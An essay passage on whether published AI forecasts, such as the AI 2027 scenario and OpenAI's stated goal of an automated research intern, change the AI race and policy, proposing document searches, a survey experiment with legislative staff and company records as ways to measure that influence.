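On the day OpenAI announced its intern, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. According to Kahn, Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared safety standards, and wrote that no lab could responsibly continue at full speed for much longer. But he also thought the strongest reason to train smarter models quickly was to build defences against dangerous AI, an argument Kahn considered circular. A competitor who read both posts would have learned that OpenAI still aimed to automate its own researchers by March 2028, even though it wanted everyone to slow down.

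### Separating a forecast's influence from the trend

The news behind a forecast could speed up the race even if nobody published the forecast, just as it could change safety researchers' plans. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats a prediction as an intervention, like a drug in a medical trial. To measure its effect, researchers need to know what would have happened without it.

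Share prices can't provide that comparison for AI 2027. The scenario came out on April 3, 2025, the day after the United States announced tariffs that sent markets sharply down, so any effect on AI companies' shares would have been impossible to detect among the much larger movements.

Researchers could instead search hearings, government briefings and investor presentations for details that people are unlikely to have found elsewhere, such as the name OpenBrain or China stealing an American company's best model in February 2027. An official could have heard from many people that AGI was close and that China was catching up, but far fewer sources mention these details. Evidence that a company used the scenario to ask for money would support Gyges's charge, while evidence that an official used it to argue for inspection technology would support the authors. Finding nothing would be weaker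 evidence, because people often don't record what persuaded them.

An experiment could also separate the effect of the date from that of the plot. Researchers would give 400 legislative staff different versions of the same story, set either in 2027 or in no particular year, with either a Chinese or an American company as OpenBrain's main rival. The staff would then say whether they supported a pause, more public money for AI companies, or talks with China. Each comparison would be between two groups of 200, enough to detect a difference of about 14 percentage points. If the Chinese rival increased support for funding and the date didn't, forecasters could keep publishing dates and change the plot.

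The best evidence on company targets is in the companies' own records. OpenAI had been counting experiments for nine months before Altman announced the intern goal. If researchers moved to automation projects soon after his announcement, before a better model gave them another reason to, the target probably changed what they did. A comparison with competitors would help show whether the target also sped up progress. If companies that had named no date automated the same research tasks at about the same time, OpenAI would probably have had its intern by September 2026 even without the target.
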